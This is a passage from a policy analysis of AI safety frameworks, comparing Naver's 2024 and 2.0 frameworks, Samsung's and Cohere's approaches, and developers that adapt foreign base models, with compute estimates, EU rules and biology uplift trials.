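Some evidence suggests that model tests miss important faults in services. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and checked whether they leaked data. Agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled the data. A test of whether a model can do the task would count that as a success, and a test for biological weapons capabilities wouldn't check how the model handles data.

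Testing a single model also doesn't show how reliable a service is when it combines several. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) describes how AI Tab handles a request for a restaurant with good parking and a free table. It searches for candidates, checks their reviews for comments on parking and then queries the booking system. Naver uses separate small models to classify the question, summarise the context, call tools and write the answer. If each of those four steps worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, all four would work about 96% of the time (0.99^4).

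The two approaches also suit harms of different frequency. AI Tab passed 3 million users within a month of its beta launch, so a fault affecting one user in 10,000 would have reached about 300 people. Sampling ordinary use is a good way to find it. A biological attack needs only one user, who would ask questions that ordinary customers never ask, and a sample of typical conversations would almost certainly miss that person.

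### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver published its first framework in June 2024, a month after it signed the Seoul commitments. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers loss of control, defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the main example. These risks were an unusual subject for a search company, and Naver put both at the top of its press release.

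For loss of control, Naver sorted AI systems into three levels: hyperscale, frontier and future. Frontier systems were the most capable ones that existed or would arrive within a few years. Naver aimed to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It set no evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems and left the cycle for future systems open.

The three-month rule may never have applied to Naver's own models. The company did not say which of them, if any, counted as frontier. In the same document, it describes its language model as "hyperscale", the level with no evaluation cycle. "Hyperscale" is also a common marketing term in South Korea, so Naver may have used it in two senses. If it meant the same thing both times, only other companies' models would have counted as frontier.

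Naver suggested using training compute to estimate the sixfold rise. Under the formula 6 × N × D, a model with twice the active parameters and three times the training tokens would qualify. This estimate could miss improvements from post-training, such as those in Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Lee, Naver more than doubled the computing power it used on reinforcement learning for its newest model, which is well short of six times. The three-month rule is the better part of the scale because it doesn't depend on compute.

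For misuse, Naver used a matrix that sorted systems by whether their purpose was general or special and by how much they needed safety guardrails. Naver could release a general-purpose system with little need for guardrails as long as it monitored the system. It would withhold a general-purpose system with a high need until it had added safety measures. It would release a special-purpose system with little need only to authorised users. For special-purpose systems with a high need, the matrix reads "Do not deploy AI systems".

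That instruction was weaker than it looks, because Naver introduced it with the words "in theory" and, in its press release, described the same situation as a delay until further measures had reduced the risk. Naver also did not define what makes the need for guardrails high, so a developer could not use a test result to look up the right cell. The scale for loss of control had a similar gap, since it set when to evaluate but not what result would call for action. These gaps are presumably why METR counts Naver among the twelve companies with a frontier safety policy but not among the nine with capability thresholds.

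### What changed in version 2.0

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, gives three reasons for the change. Naver is building AI into its existing services, and the same model can carry different risks in each. Those services increasingly combine several models, including other companies', and the combination can create risks. Policy and law have also changed, most notably with South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

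Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, made the same case at a forum in Seoul the next day. He argued that the challenge now goes beyond "simply making a single model safe" to designing services that tens of millions of people use (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

The first two reasons are sound, as the shopping agent and the restaurant booking show, but they are reasons for adding checks on services to the checks on models. Naver writes that safety management needs to "extend from the model to the service", and that reviews must go beyond individual models to "also" examine combinations. A company could accept all of this and keep its three-month evaluations, and Naver gives no reason for leaving them out.

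| Element | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, especially frontier models | Services, including those that combine several models |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life and physical safety, economic loss and unjust discrimination |
| Who is at risk | Humanity, for loss of control | Users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem" |
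| When Naver assesses | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, depending on the service |
| What decides the measures | Purpose and need for guardrails | Domain, scope of use and expected impact |
| Strictest response | "Do not deploy AI systems" | Impact assessment before launch, then continued safety evaluations |
| Final decision | Board of directors | Board of directors |

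Version 2.0 begins with a grid of nine categories, which pairs each of the three groups at risk with each of the three kinds of harm. A biological weapon would fit under the lives and physical safety of members of society, but loss of control has no obvious place. Naver says it refined the misuse risks from 2024 and doesn't mention loss of control, although it promises to look for new risks as AI agents begin to act on their own.

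Naver then uses a second matrix to choose safety measures. It first checks whether a service belongs to a "special domain", an area in which the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI. If it does, and the expected impact is high, Naver carries out an impact assessment before launch and keeps evaluating the service afterwards. Naver takes suitable safety measures in advance for special-domain services with low impact, and for general services that have many uses or could have a high impact. For narrow, low-impact services, it sets up basic measures and deals with problems after launch.

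The hypothetical shopping agent would probably fall into the narrow category, unless Naver rated the financial harm from bad purchases as high. The chatbot would count as broad. A health adviser built on the same model would probably belong to a special domain and get the full assessment. These distinctions between products are sensible, but the model would be equally able to help with a weapon in all three products, and nothing in the matrix depends on that ability.

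No cell of the new matrix requires Naver to withhold a service either. The company says it uses safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, so it would presumably delay a service that failed. But it doesn't publish the standards or promise a delay. A phrase such as "safety measures suited to the service context" is as vague as the wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised in the earlier frameworks.

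Naver's next large model shows what the change could mean in practice. In September 2026 the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a foundation model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). 장 (2026) reports in *네이버, '보안 AI' 품었다…GPU·데이터·실증 역량 앞세워* that the project has 830 terabytes of security data and 32 participating organisations. A model that is good at finding software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Under the 2024 matrix it would have been a special-purpose system, available only to authorised users, if at all. Under version 2.0 its treatment depends on whether the service falls under the AI Basic Act's high-impact areas and on how much harm Naver expects from it. The published rule no longer requires Naver to restrict access, though Naver may well do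 so anyway and the government may insist on it.

Other parts of version 2.0 are stronger than what they replaced. In March 2026, Naver founded an AI Safety Center that supports the teams running its services and is meant to stay independent of them. A consultation process called CHEC 2.0 now applies from the planning of a service until after its launch, and Naver used it for AI Tab. In September, the company also published a progress report with examples of the framework in use (정, 2026, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*), and few developers behind the frontier disclose that much.

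The headline of Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) lists 110 risks and 10,000 checks, or about 91 checks per risk if Naver spread them evenly. Even a service that passed all 91 could have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a service that fails that often has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. That many checks can find common faults, but for rare and severe misuse, more checks of the same kind would help less than a few weeks of work by experts who try to get the most dangerous help the model can give.

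### Whether the 2024 framework is still in force

Naver has probably replaced its 2024 framework, though it doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn it. The company now calls that framework "ASF Beta", and Lee describes version 2.0 as an update of it. In August 2026, Naver's AI safety page offered the company's ethics principles and version 2.0 for download, but not the 2024 framework.

Two details suggest that Naver may not have abandoned its 2024 framework. The original English post, Naver (2024), was still online in July 2026, and one copy of the framework names the AI Safety Center as its manager. The centre has existed only since March 2026, so Naver must have edited that copy since then, which would be odd if it had already abandoned the policy. But Naver may have updated the name a few months before the replacement was ready.

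Naver may also still evaluate its models without promising to. It says the AI Safety Center examines safety "from the model to the service", and 정 describes version 2.0 as covering models' performance and risk level as well as user protection. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to a three-month schedule, because its current framework doesn't contain one.

METR counts Naver among its twelve adopters because of Naver's 2024 document. A strict reader could now count eleven, since version 2.0 mentions neither loss of control nor weapons of mass destruction. Naver would then have adopted a frontier safety policy and later moved away from it, which makes it a more informative case than a company that never wrote one.

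### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung never had a model-level policy. Its five-page *AI Safety Framework* contains no capability threshold and covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or household appliance instead of in a data centre. The company uses public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and compares its model's results with those of reference models. A red team also attacks the system as an outsider would, in an isolated test environment, to find security weaknesses.

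After a bad assessment result, Samsung's development team considers options such as retraining the model or "selecting a more safe model to deploy" before the reassessment. This is reasonable for a phone maker, because the model is a component and replacing it with a safer one makes the phone safe. But if a company has trained a dangerous model, choosing another for its product solves only part of the problem, because the first model still exists and someone could steal or release it.

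There is a decent argument that on-device models need no capability threshold, because a model that fits in a phone's memory is much smaller than the best models in data centres and usually much less capable. But the customer owns the hardware that stores the weights, so a skilled user may be able to extract them, and the company can't monitor what happens next. Distillation also keeps making small models better. The argument from size would be more convincing if Samsung published a test result to support it.

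Samsung says in *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated in June 2026, that it met its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing its AI Safety Framework. The document doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed and which include the promise to set thresholds for severe risks. METR (2025) didn't analyze Samsung's framework but mentioned it in a footnote, together with IBM's, as one of several "similar documents".

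The same page describes safety checks that go somewhat beyond the framework. They cover the misuse of generated results and "dangerous information", so Samsung may already test its models for some of the same risks as a frontier developer would. The page doesn't specify how dangerous the information would have to be for Samsung to act, or what action it would take.

Both Korean companies have also obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. This kind of assurance suits products well. Samsung's appliance business was certified in 2023, and Naver was certified for AI Tab in November 2026 (박, 2026, *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득*). For Samsung's certificate, the Korea Standards Association assessed whether the business properly managed security, fairness, transparency and data quality, which customers can reasonably value.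 But a company could pass with a model well above a biological threshold, because the certificate covers management rather than what the model can do.

### Product companies that set thresholds

Having a product business doesn't by itself explain the lack of thresholds, because Microsoft and Amazon have them. Both sell other companies access to AI models through their cloud businesses, and both are among METR's nine. So are Google DeepMind and Meta, and Google and Meta run some of the world's most popular consumer services. Google has at least as much reason as Naver to worry about what AI does inside a search engine, yet it also has a policy for the underlying models.

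The most useful comparison is with IBM, which, like Microsoft, is a large American company that sells software and cloud services to businesses and signed the Seoul commitments. But METR lists no IBM framework for severe risks. An obvious difference is that Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its customers as well as training its own, whereas IBM's own models are well behind the frontier. Cohere fits the same pattern. It sells to businesses, its models are behind the frontier, and its framework has no capability thresholds, though it also has its own objections to thresholds.

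Hosting models may matter as much as training them. A cloud company that rents out access to a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will build, so it can't assess every service in advance. It also holds model weights that thieves would want. It therefore has reason to assess what the model could do in anyone's hands. Microsoft and Amazon both train and host models, with Amazon hosting Anthropic's models alongside its own, so it's hard to tell from these two companies which influence is stronger. A company that hosted the best models but trained none would be a better test.

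The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, set thresholds without having one of the strongest models. Z.ai and Moonshot have no frameworks, even though they release model weights for anyone to use, which is far from offering a finished product. The companies are few and differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports only a modest conclusion. A product focus explains quite well why Naver and Samsung wrote the kind of document they did, but not why they have no capability thresholds, since product companies with access to stronger models have added them.

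OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their thresholds for models when they widened their checks to services and agents, but Naver's new framework drops the nearest thing it had to a threshold. Korean coverage tends to miss this distinction. 유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, presents Naver and Kakao, the Korean internet company, as moving in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from checking models to managing the risks of services and agents. That description is accurate for the services, but it leaves out the difference in how the companies treat model thresholds.

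Some developers may focus on products because they are behind the frontier. In 2024 Naver advertised that it was the third in the world to build a "hyperscale sovereign language model". In July 2026 Lee Ki-chang, who directs its work on large models, told reporters, "Our goal is not to rank first in every benchmark". Naver wanted a model that performs best when people search, buy and book. A company that can't match the best general models has a good commercial reason to compete on services instead, and it is then natural to assess those services.

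Naver's own scores fit this account. With the average of comparable foreign models set at 100, its new model scored 108 for service quality, 104 for basic skills such as following instructions, and 97 for specialised skills such as doctoral-level science. The last score is the most relevant to biological weapons, but it compares the model only with others of the same class, so it doesn't show how far the model is from any threshold. Naver says it wants to close the gap with the world's best in specialised skills, but version 2.0 has no rule that would require a new evaluation if it succeeds.

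## Building on foreign base models

Many developers behind the frontier adapt a base model from an American, Chinese or French company to a local language or market instead of training their own from scratch. They may think that testing for dangerous capabilities is the job of the company that trained the base model. This is an inference by observers, as none of the adapters below has given it as a reason for having no framework.

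The inference is partly reasonable, since adapting a model often adds little to its capabilities. But most of the base models below come from companies that haven't published a framework, and local developers that train from scratch haven't adopted frameworks either.

### Three forms of dependence

A company can send requests to a foreign model through an interface while the weights stay on the foreign company's servers. Sakana AI's Fugu, for example, passes work to a pool of other companies' models, and Naver also uses some outside models in its services. The local company can write the model's standing instructions, filter requests and answers, and choose its customers. But it can test the model only as the foreign company serves it, with the usual refusals in place, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability. It also can't control when the foreign company changes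 or withdraws the model.

If the foreign company has published its weights, a local developer can download and fine-tune them, usually on questions paired with good answers. Having a full copy of the model also lets the developer properly elicit its capabilities, by removing its refusals and running as many trials as the budget allows. However, the developer cannot inspect the original training data, or be sure of removing something the model learned from it.

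Continued pre-training resumes the kind of training that produced the base model. The model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, often tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it now in the local language. The developer chooses this text and could leave out material on pathogens or hacking. That would limit what the model learns from then on, but it wouldn't remove what the base model has already learned.

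Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an interface, where the customer supplies the examples but never holds the weights. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says that control of the weights may be important in deciding whether the seller or the customer modified the model.

### Models with a foreign base

Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes in unusual detail how the company adapted Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI. Sarvam collected 11.5 million prompts, cut them to 3.7 million, and had other companies' models write the answers. It used about a third of these for training in Indian languages. After fine-tuning the model on this data, Sarvam used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics, programming and following instructions. Scores on Indian-language tests rose by an average of 20% relative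 to the base model.

Sarvam AI also found that some of its training answers had a political slant. One answer to a question about American electoral districts repeated Chinese foreign policy. The company screened the answers with a model and regenerated the roughly 0.5% that were flagged. The slant came from the models that wrote the answers, probably DeepSeek's, rather than from Mistral's weights, so even a perfect assessment by Mistral of its own model could have missed it.

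ELYZA, a Japanese company, has built on both American and Chinese base models. *Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B* describes two models that ELYZA made from Meta's Llama 3 through additional pre-training and post-training. For a later reasoning model, the company post-trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on synthetic data containing long worked solutions.

T-Tech, the technology company of the Russian bank T-Bank, has built two generations of its T-pro model on Alibaba's Qwen models. T-Tech's *T-pro-it-1.0* lists 140 billion tokens of continued pre-training of Qwen 2.5, then 2 billion tokens of fine-tuning. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) describes the next version, which started from Qwen3-32B. T-Tech replaced 34,000 rarely used vocabulary entries with Cyrillic ones and trained the model on another 40 billion tokens, mostly instructions and answers. A larger Qwen model rewrote all the answers, so T-pro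 2.0 depends on Alibaba for much of its training data as well as its starting weights.

The base of Rakuten AI 3.0 is less certain. Rakuten (2026) released the model in March, describing it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and credited "the best from the open source community" without naming a base. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that users found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, a scale that Coinlive says matches DeepSeek V3.

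A shared architecture doesn't prove shared weights, since Rakuten could have copied the design and trained its own. But for *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, an outside developer, TylorShine, subtracted the weights of a DeepSeek V3 release from Rakuten's and added the difference to a DeepSeek reasoning model. That procedure makes sense only if Rakuten's weights were derived from DeepSeek's. Rakuten therefore very likely built on a DeepSeek model, although its announcement doesn't confirm this.

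Rakuten had been more open about an earlier model. NVIDIA's *rakuten / rakutenai-7b-instruct* names Mistral-7B as that model's base. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, quotes a Japanese AI researcher who asked why the company had become vague, and reports anger that a model with a Chinese base had received Japanese subsidies. If a developer doesn't name its base model, its customers can't look up the original developer's tests or rely on its assessment, even if a good one exists.

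### How much an adapter adds

The argument for leaving the tests to the original developer is that an adapted model adds little risk. Anyone who wants a model's help with a weapon can already download Qwen or DeepSeek. A version with better Japanese or Russian gives that person little extra help, unless language was the obstacle, and the large base models already handle many languages. If the original developer has checked the base model for dangerous abilities, a second check would mostly repeat the first.

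T-pro 2.0 is good evidence for this view. It clearly beats Qwen3-32B on tests of Russian dialogue, scoring 72.6 against 59.6 on one set of hard user questions. The two are about equal on difficult reasoning, where T-pro scores 0.704 and Qwen 0.706 on a Russian version of a 2024 mathematics competition, and 0.591 and 0.606 on graduate-level science. The team didn't train T-pro specifically to use tools, and expects it to be about as good as Qwen or slightly worse at tasks that require them. Serious hacking depends heavily on tools, so T-pro probably adds very little hacking risk, although the team didn't test this.

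The amount of training is also small. Suppose a developer takes a model with 37 billion active parameters, the number in Rakuten AI 3.0, and trains it on another 100 billion tokens. By the formula 6 × N × D, this takes:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

If the original developer trained the base on 14.8 trillion tokens, it used:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

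The adapter added less than 1%. Rakuten's announcement gives no token count, so the figure of 100 billion is only an illustration, but it is similar to T-Tech's 140 billion.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. To exceed that threshold, the developer in the example would have to add about 4.9 trillion tokens, almost fifty times as many as it did.

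If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the base counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other base. The second threshold is low enough that the developer in the example would reach it with 150 billion tokens, and the first T-pro, at about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, came close. A company adapting a base model therefore has good reason to work out how much compute the base took to train.

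The rule can apply to developers in Japan, India and Russia, because uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the European market. But few of them will qualify as providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers do so "only in exceptional circumstances", and that their duties are then generally limited to the modification. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

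The Commission's reasoning partly supports the adapters. It considers that, above the line, the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how the modification changes that risk, so the modifier has to assess it. Below the line, the original provider's assessment is presumably good enough. But the Act requires that assessment only for models with systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The base model in the example took a third of that. Unless the Commission designated the base model or it matched the most advanced models, neither company would have to test it for systemic risk.

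Systems that call other companies' models fit the rule even less well. Caputo warns that the Act's focus on "models" is becoming a weakness as systems and agents become important sources of risk. Sakana AI can build Fugu without modifying any model, so there is no modification for the one-third test to measure. Each supplier may have assessed its own model, but the combination can outperform each model in it, and Sakana is best placed to test the combination.

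### Whether the original developer tested the base

The argument from marginal risk works only if someone has assessed the base model and published enough for developers adapting it to use. The table shows which of the original developers had a capability-threshold framework in 2026.

| Adapted model | Base model | Original developer | Framework with thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral Small | Mistral AI (France) | None found |
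| Llama-3-ELYZA-JP | Llama 3 | Meta (United States) | Yes |
| ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba (China) | None found |
| T-pro-it-1.0 and T-pro 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3-32B | Alibaba (China) | None found |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | DeepSeek V3 (reported) | DeepSeek (China) | None found |

Of Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, only Meta had a capability-threshold safety framework. The Future of Life Institute gave the other three an F for risk assessment, which doesn't prove that they ran no tests. A company without a framework can still publish results for a particular model. But a developer adapting one of their models could not rely on them for a published threshold to compare its own model with.

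ELYZA's switch from Llama to Qwen is a small test of the argument. With Llama, ELYZA could point to a developer that has set capability thresholds, although a general framework doesn't show what Meta found in that particular model. With Qwen, it could no longer point to such a developer. If ELYZA had been relying on the original developer's safety work, the switch gave it a reason to do more testing of its own.

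Government tests could fill part of the gap. The British and American institutes have measured the hacking ability of several recent Chinese models, and a developer adapting one of those models could cite the results. But the tests mostly cover the newest and strongest models, and they cover hacking more than biology.

Adapters tend to pass responsibility to their customers. T-Tech writes that responsibility for putting T-pro-it-1.0 into commercial products "lies entirely with those who choose to deploy it". Rakuten warns of unsafe outputs in its model card and asks users to put suitable safeguards in place. This is normal for open models, and the customer does control the final product. But a bank that installs a Russian-language assistant is much less able than T-Tech or Alibaba to test the model for biological weapons risks, and nobody will run that test if each company in the chain leaves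 it to another.

The checks that adapters do run mostly cover their own contribution. *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (Saito and Hirate, 2025), presented to a Japanese government panel in October 2025, describes Rakuten's safety measures. Rakuten keeps sensitive data out of its training sets and was adding guardrails and monitoring against malicious prompts. Because of the way Rakuten develops its models, the presenters saw no major concern about poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. That view is reasonable for data that Rakuten collects itself, but it can't extend to text that Mistral or DeepSeek used years earlier, which Rakuten has probably never seen.

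### What fine-tuning can change

Even a thorough assessment of the base model may no longer be accurate after someone has adapted it. Further training may weaken the model's refusals, for example. AISI has pointed out that users of open-weight models can often undo refusal training on purpose. Refusals can also weaken by accident, because training examples that reward only helpful answers do nothing to preserve them.

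A developer adapting a base model could check for this with little effort by giving the base and adapted models the same harmful requests and counting how often each refuses. Sarvam AI compares its model with Mistral Small on 22 benchmarks, but none measures refusal rates. The T-pro 2.0 team tests knowledge, dialogue and reasoning. It also filters its training data for toxicity and safety, which should help, but its public demonstration has no server-side filter beyond what is built into the models, so nothing else would catch a harmful answer if training had weakened their refusals.

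The other worry is that a developer who adapts a model makes it more capable. Sarvam-M differs sharply from T-pro in this respect. It scores 0.44 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 0.23 for its base model, Mistral Small, and 0.81 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 0.69. Most of the difference between Sarvam-M and T-pro probably comes from their base models. T-Tech adapted Qwen3-32B, which was already a reasoning model, whereas Sarvam AI added a reasoning mode to a model that had none and tested Sarvam-M with that mode on.

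So the adapters most likely to change a model's risk are those that add a kind of training the base lacked. More Russian text makes a model better at Russian, but reinforcement learning on programming can also improve skills useful for hacking, and it may take far less than a third of the original compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking score more than doubled on an unchanged base, is an extreme example, although Moonshot was adapting its own model. A third party with enough money could attempt something similar on open weights, and its customers would learn little about the result from an assessment of the original model.

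### Securing weights that are already public

Most published frameworks include a promise to protect model weights from theft, but that promise would achieve little for a developer that adapts an open model. Alibaba offers Qwen as a free download, and T-Tech also publishes its adapted version, T-pro, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing either from T-Tech. A promise to halt development or release would also lose much of its value, because people would still have Qwen if T-Tech withheld T-pro.

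This is a good reason for an adapter not to copy a frontier company's whole framework, since security against well-equipped thieves is one of its more demanding parts. It is a weaker reason to have no framework at all, because if the adapter's own changes made the model much better at hacking, the adapter could keep the new weights private and protect them. That would matter for a specialised model, such as the cybersecurity one that Naver's consortium is developing, if it turned out much more capable than its base model.

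A developer that adapts a foreign base model could write a short framework that compares the adapted model with the base. The developer would test both on the same hacking and biology questions, define how large a gap counts as a significant increase, and promise not to publish weights that exceeded it. This would limit the capabilities the developer added but would not address a base that was already dangerous. To cover that case, the developer would also need a fixed threshold, and its main remedy would be to choose another base.

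### Developers that train from scratch

Local developers that do their own pre-training are no more likely to have frameworks, which suggests that dependence on foreign models is not the main reason developers lack them. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B from scratch, and Sber pre-trains GigaChat with a focus on Russian. The T-pro 2.0 team describes YandexGPT-5-Lite, from the Russian internet company Yandex, as fully pre-trained rather than adapted. None of these companies appears on METR's list, and none can cite a foreign developer's assessment of its base model.

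Sarvam AI allows a comparison within one company because it adapted a French model to make Sarvam-M, then built the much larger Sarvam-105B itself. It has withdrawn Sarvam-M from its chat service and, in *Sarvam-M (Deprecated)*, tells users to move to Sarvam-105B. The company does not seem to have adopted a capability-threshold framework after this change.

Using a foreign base model could still matter in these cases. It might be why a developer that adapts one has no framework, while a developer that trains from scratch has none because its models are weak. But weakness could explain both, since the adapters' models are also well behind the frontier, and nothing in the companies' behaviour suggests that the foreign base has an additional effect. A developer that had trained a strong model itself would be a better test, and several governments now want such a developer.

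### National models

Access to a foreign model can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the American government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company had to disable them for everyone. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that four days later, the French prime minister announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology.

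On 1 July, Japan set out plans to invest about US$6 billion in a homegrown model from Noetra, a Japanese consortium, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Officials can hardly have drawn up a programme of that size in the under three weeks since the cut-off, so the cut-off probably strengthened an existing policy. South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) similarly reports that the cut-off "also highlighted" the risks of relying on foreign AI.

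Models developed with national subsidies may still be built on foreign base models. Japan's GENIAC scheme, which subsidises computing power for AI developers, paid part of the cost of training Rakuten AI 3.0. It also supported a reasoning model from KARAKURI, and KARAKURI (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as the model's base. Open weights protect against a sudden loss of access, because nobody can revoke a file that a company has already downloaded. Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed* quotes a researcher, Tasuku Kashiwamura, who recommends open models in cyber defence for this reason. If Japanese companies follow that advice, more of them will adapt existing models and depend on whatever testing the original developers did.

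Noetra's project is larger. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports plans for 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, each chip would need to sustain about 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is well within the ability of current data-centre chips. With that much hardware, the consortium could no longer cite a foreign base model or a lack of compute as a reason for not adopting a safety framework.

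Sakana AI may face the question sooner. Besides running Fugu, it fine-tunes open weights from Meta and DeepSeek to make a Japanese model called Namazu, according to Faisal (2026) in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*. It is now pre-training its own model, Sawara, for factories, government offices and defence. One aim is to depend less on foreign technology in cybersecurity and defence, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*.

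Sakana will choose Sawara's training data and hold the only copy of the weights until it decides to share them with others. Filtering dangerous material out of the data and guarding the weights would both be worthwhile. However, the company plans to install the model on customers' premises, which will make theft harder to prevent. Sakana aims to release a smaller version in early 2027. If that version comes with a usage policy but no test for dangerous capabilities, the reason can't be that another company had already tested the model.

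## Doubts about dangerous-capability thresholds

A company may also go without capability thresholds because it thinks the science behind them is poor. It should then object to them even if its own model were the best in the world, whereas a company that is merely behind the frontier can accept a threshold as sensible and expect to reach it in a year or two. In practice the two positions are hard to tell apart, because doubting a threshold is convenient for a company whose models wouldn't reach it anyway.

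Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has stated this doubt more clearly than any other developer. Its criticism of the evidence was mostly fair in early 2025, but trials published in 2026 have addressed much of it. Other sceptics argue that a weaker model adds no risk, that deepfakes and fraud matter more, or that existing frameworks are too vague to be worth copying. These arguments have some merit, but they mostly support writing a better framework rather than having none.

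### Cohere's objection

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, from February 2025, describes how other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere says it takes another approach because it considers studies of whether such abilities will arise and cause harm "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

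Cohere argues that research on biological weapons examines access to information but ignores the other steps, such as obtaining materials and producing the agent. It also says researchers don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Cohere therefore focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When it announced the framework, it wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025).

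The framework includes a short list of example harms. Cohere rates discrimination by a tool that summarises job applications as high in both likelihood and severity, partly because there is a lot of research on it. The company rates malware as severe but unlikely, because employers usually control what their staff do with company software. Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

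The reasoning resembles that of Naver's service-based framework, published in July 2026, and has the same gap. Cohere itself lists model theft as a risk, and a thief wouldn't follow an employer's rules. Some customers also run Cohere's models on their own premises, where Cohere cannot monitor their use.

Cohere said it would update the framework as it developed new practices. In December 2026 Cohere still called the framework the first published version in its announcement, so it doesn't seem to have revised the framework in response to newer research.

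### What a no-regression test can't detect

Cohere considers a new model ready for release when tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". It calls this its "bright line", and its chief scientist has the final say. The rule is more definite than the "as appropriate" clauses in many other frameworks, and it suits the harms Cohere worries about most. If a new model wrote less secure code than the old one, or treated job applicants less fairly, a good set of tests would show it.

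Regression tests are designed to detect losses of quality, but a dangerous capability is usually an improvement. A model that had become far better at virology or at finding software flaws would pass these tests, probably with higher scores than its predecessor.

Tests of refusals don't fully solve this problem. Suppose the old and new models both answer 5% of harmful requests, but the new model's answers are ten times as useful to an attacker. The tests show no regression because the refusal rate hasn't changed, yet the expected help per request (the share answered multiplied by the usefulness of an answer) has risen tenfold.

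A series of small declines could also escape notice. If the tests can't distinguish a one-point fall in the refusal rate from chance, a company's models could go from answering 1% of harmful requests to answering 11% over ten releases without ever failing. Comparing each model only with the one before it might miss this decline, which comparison with a fixed reference would catch. The rule also doesn't establish that the first model was safe.

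### Trials with novices

Cohere's complaint about comparisons with the internet was a little too broad even when Cohere made it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. But the experiment was small and the teams only wrote plans, so Cohere was right that the evidence was thin.

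Three larger studies from 2026 compare AI with the internet. In the most realistic one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a working biology laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they could complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

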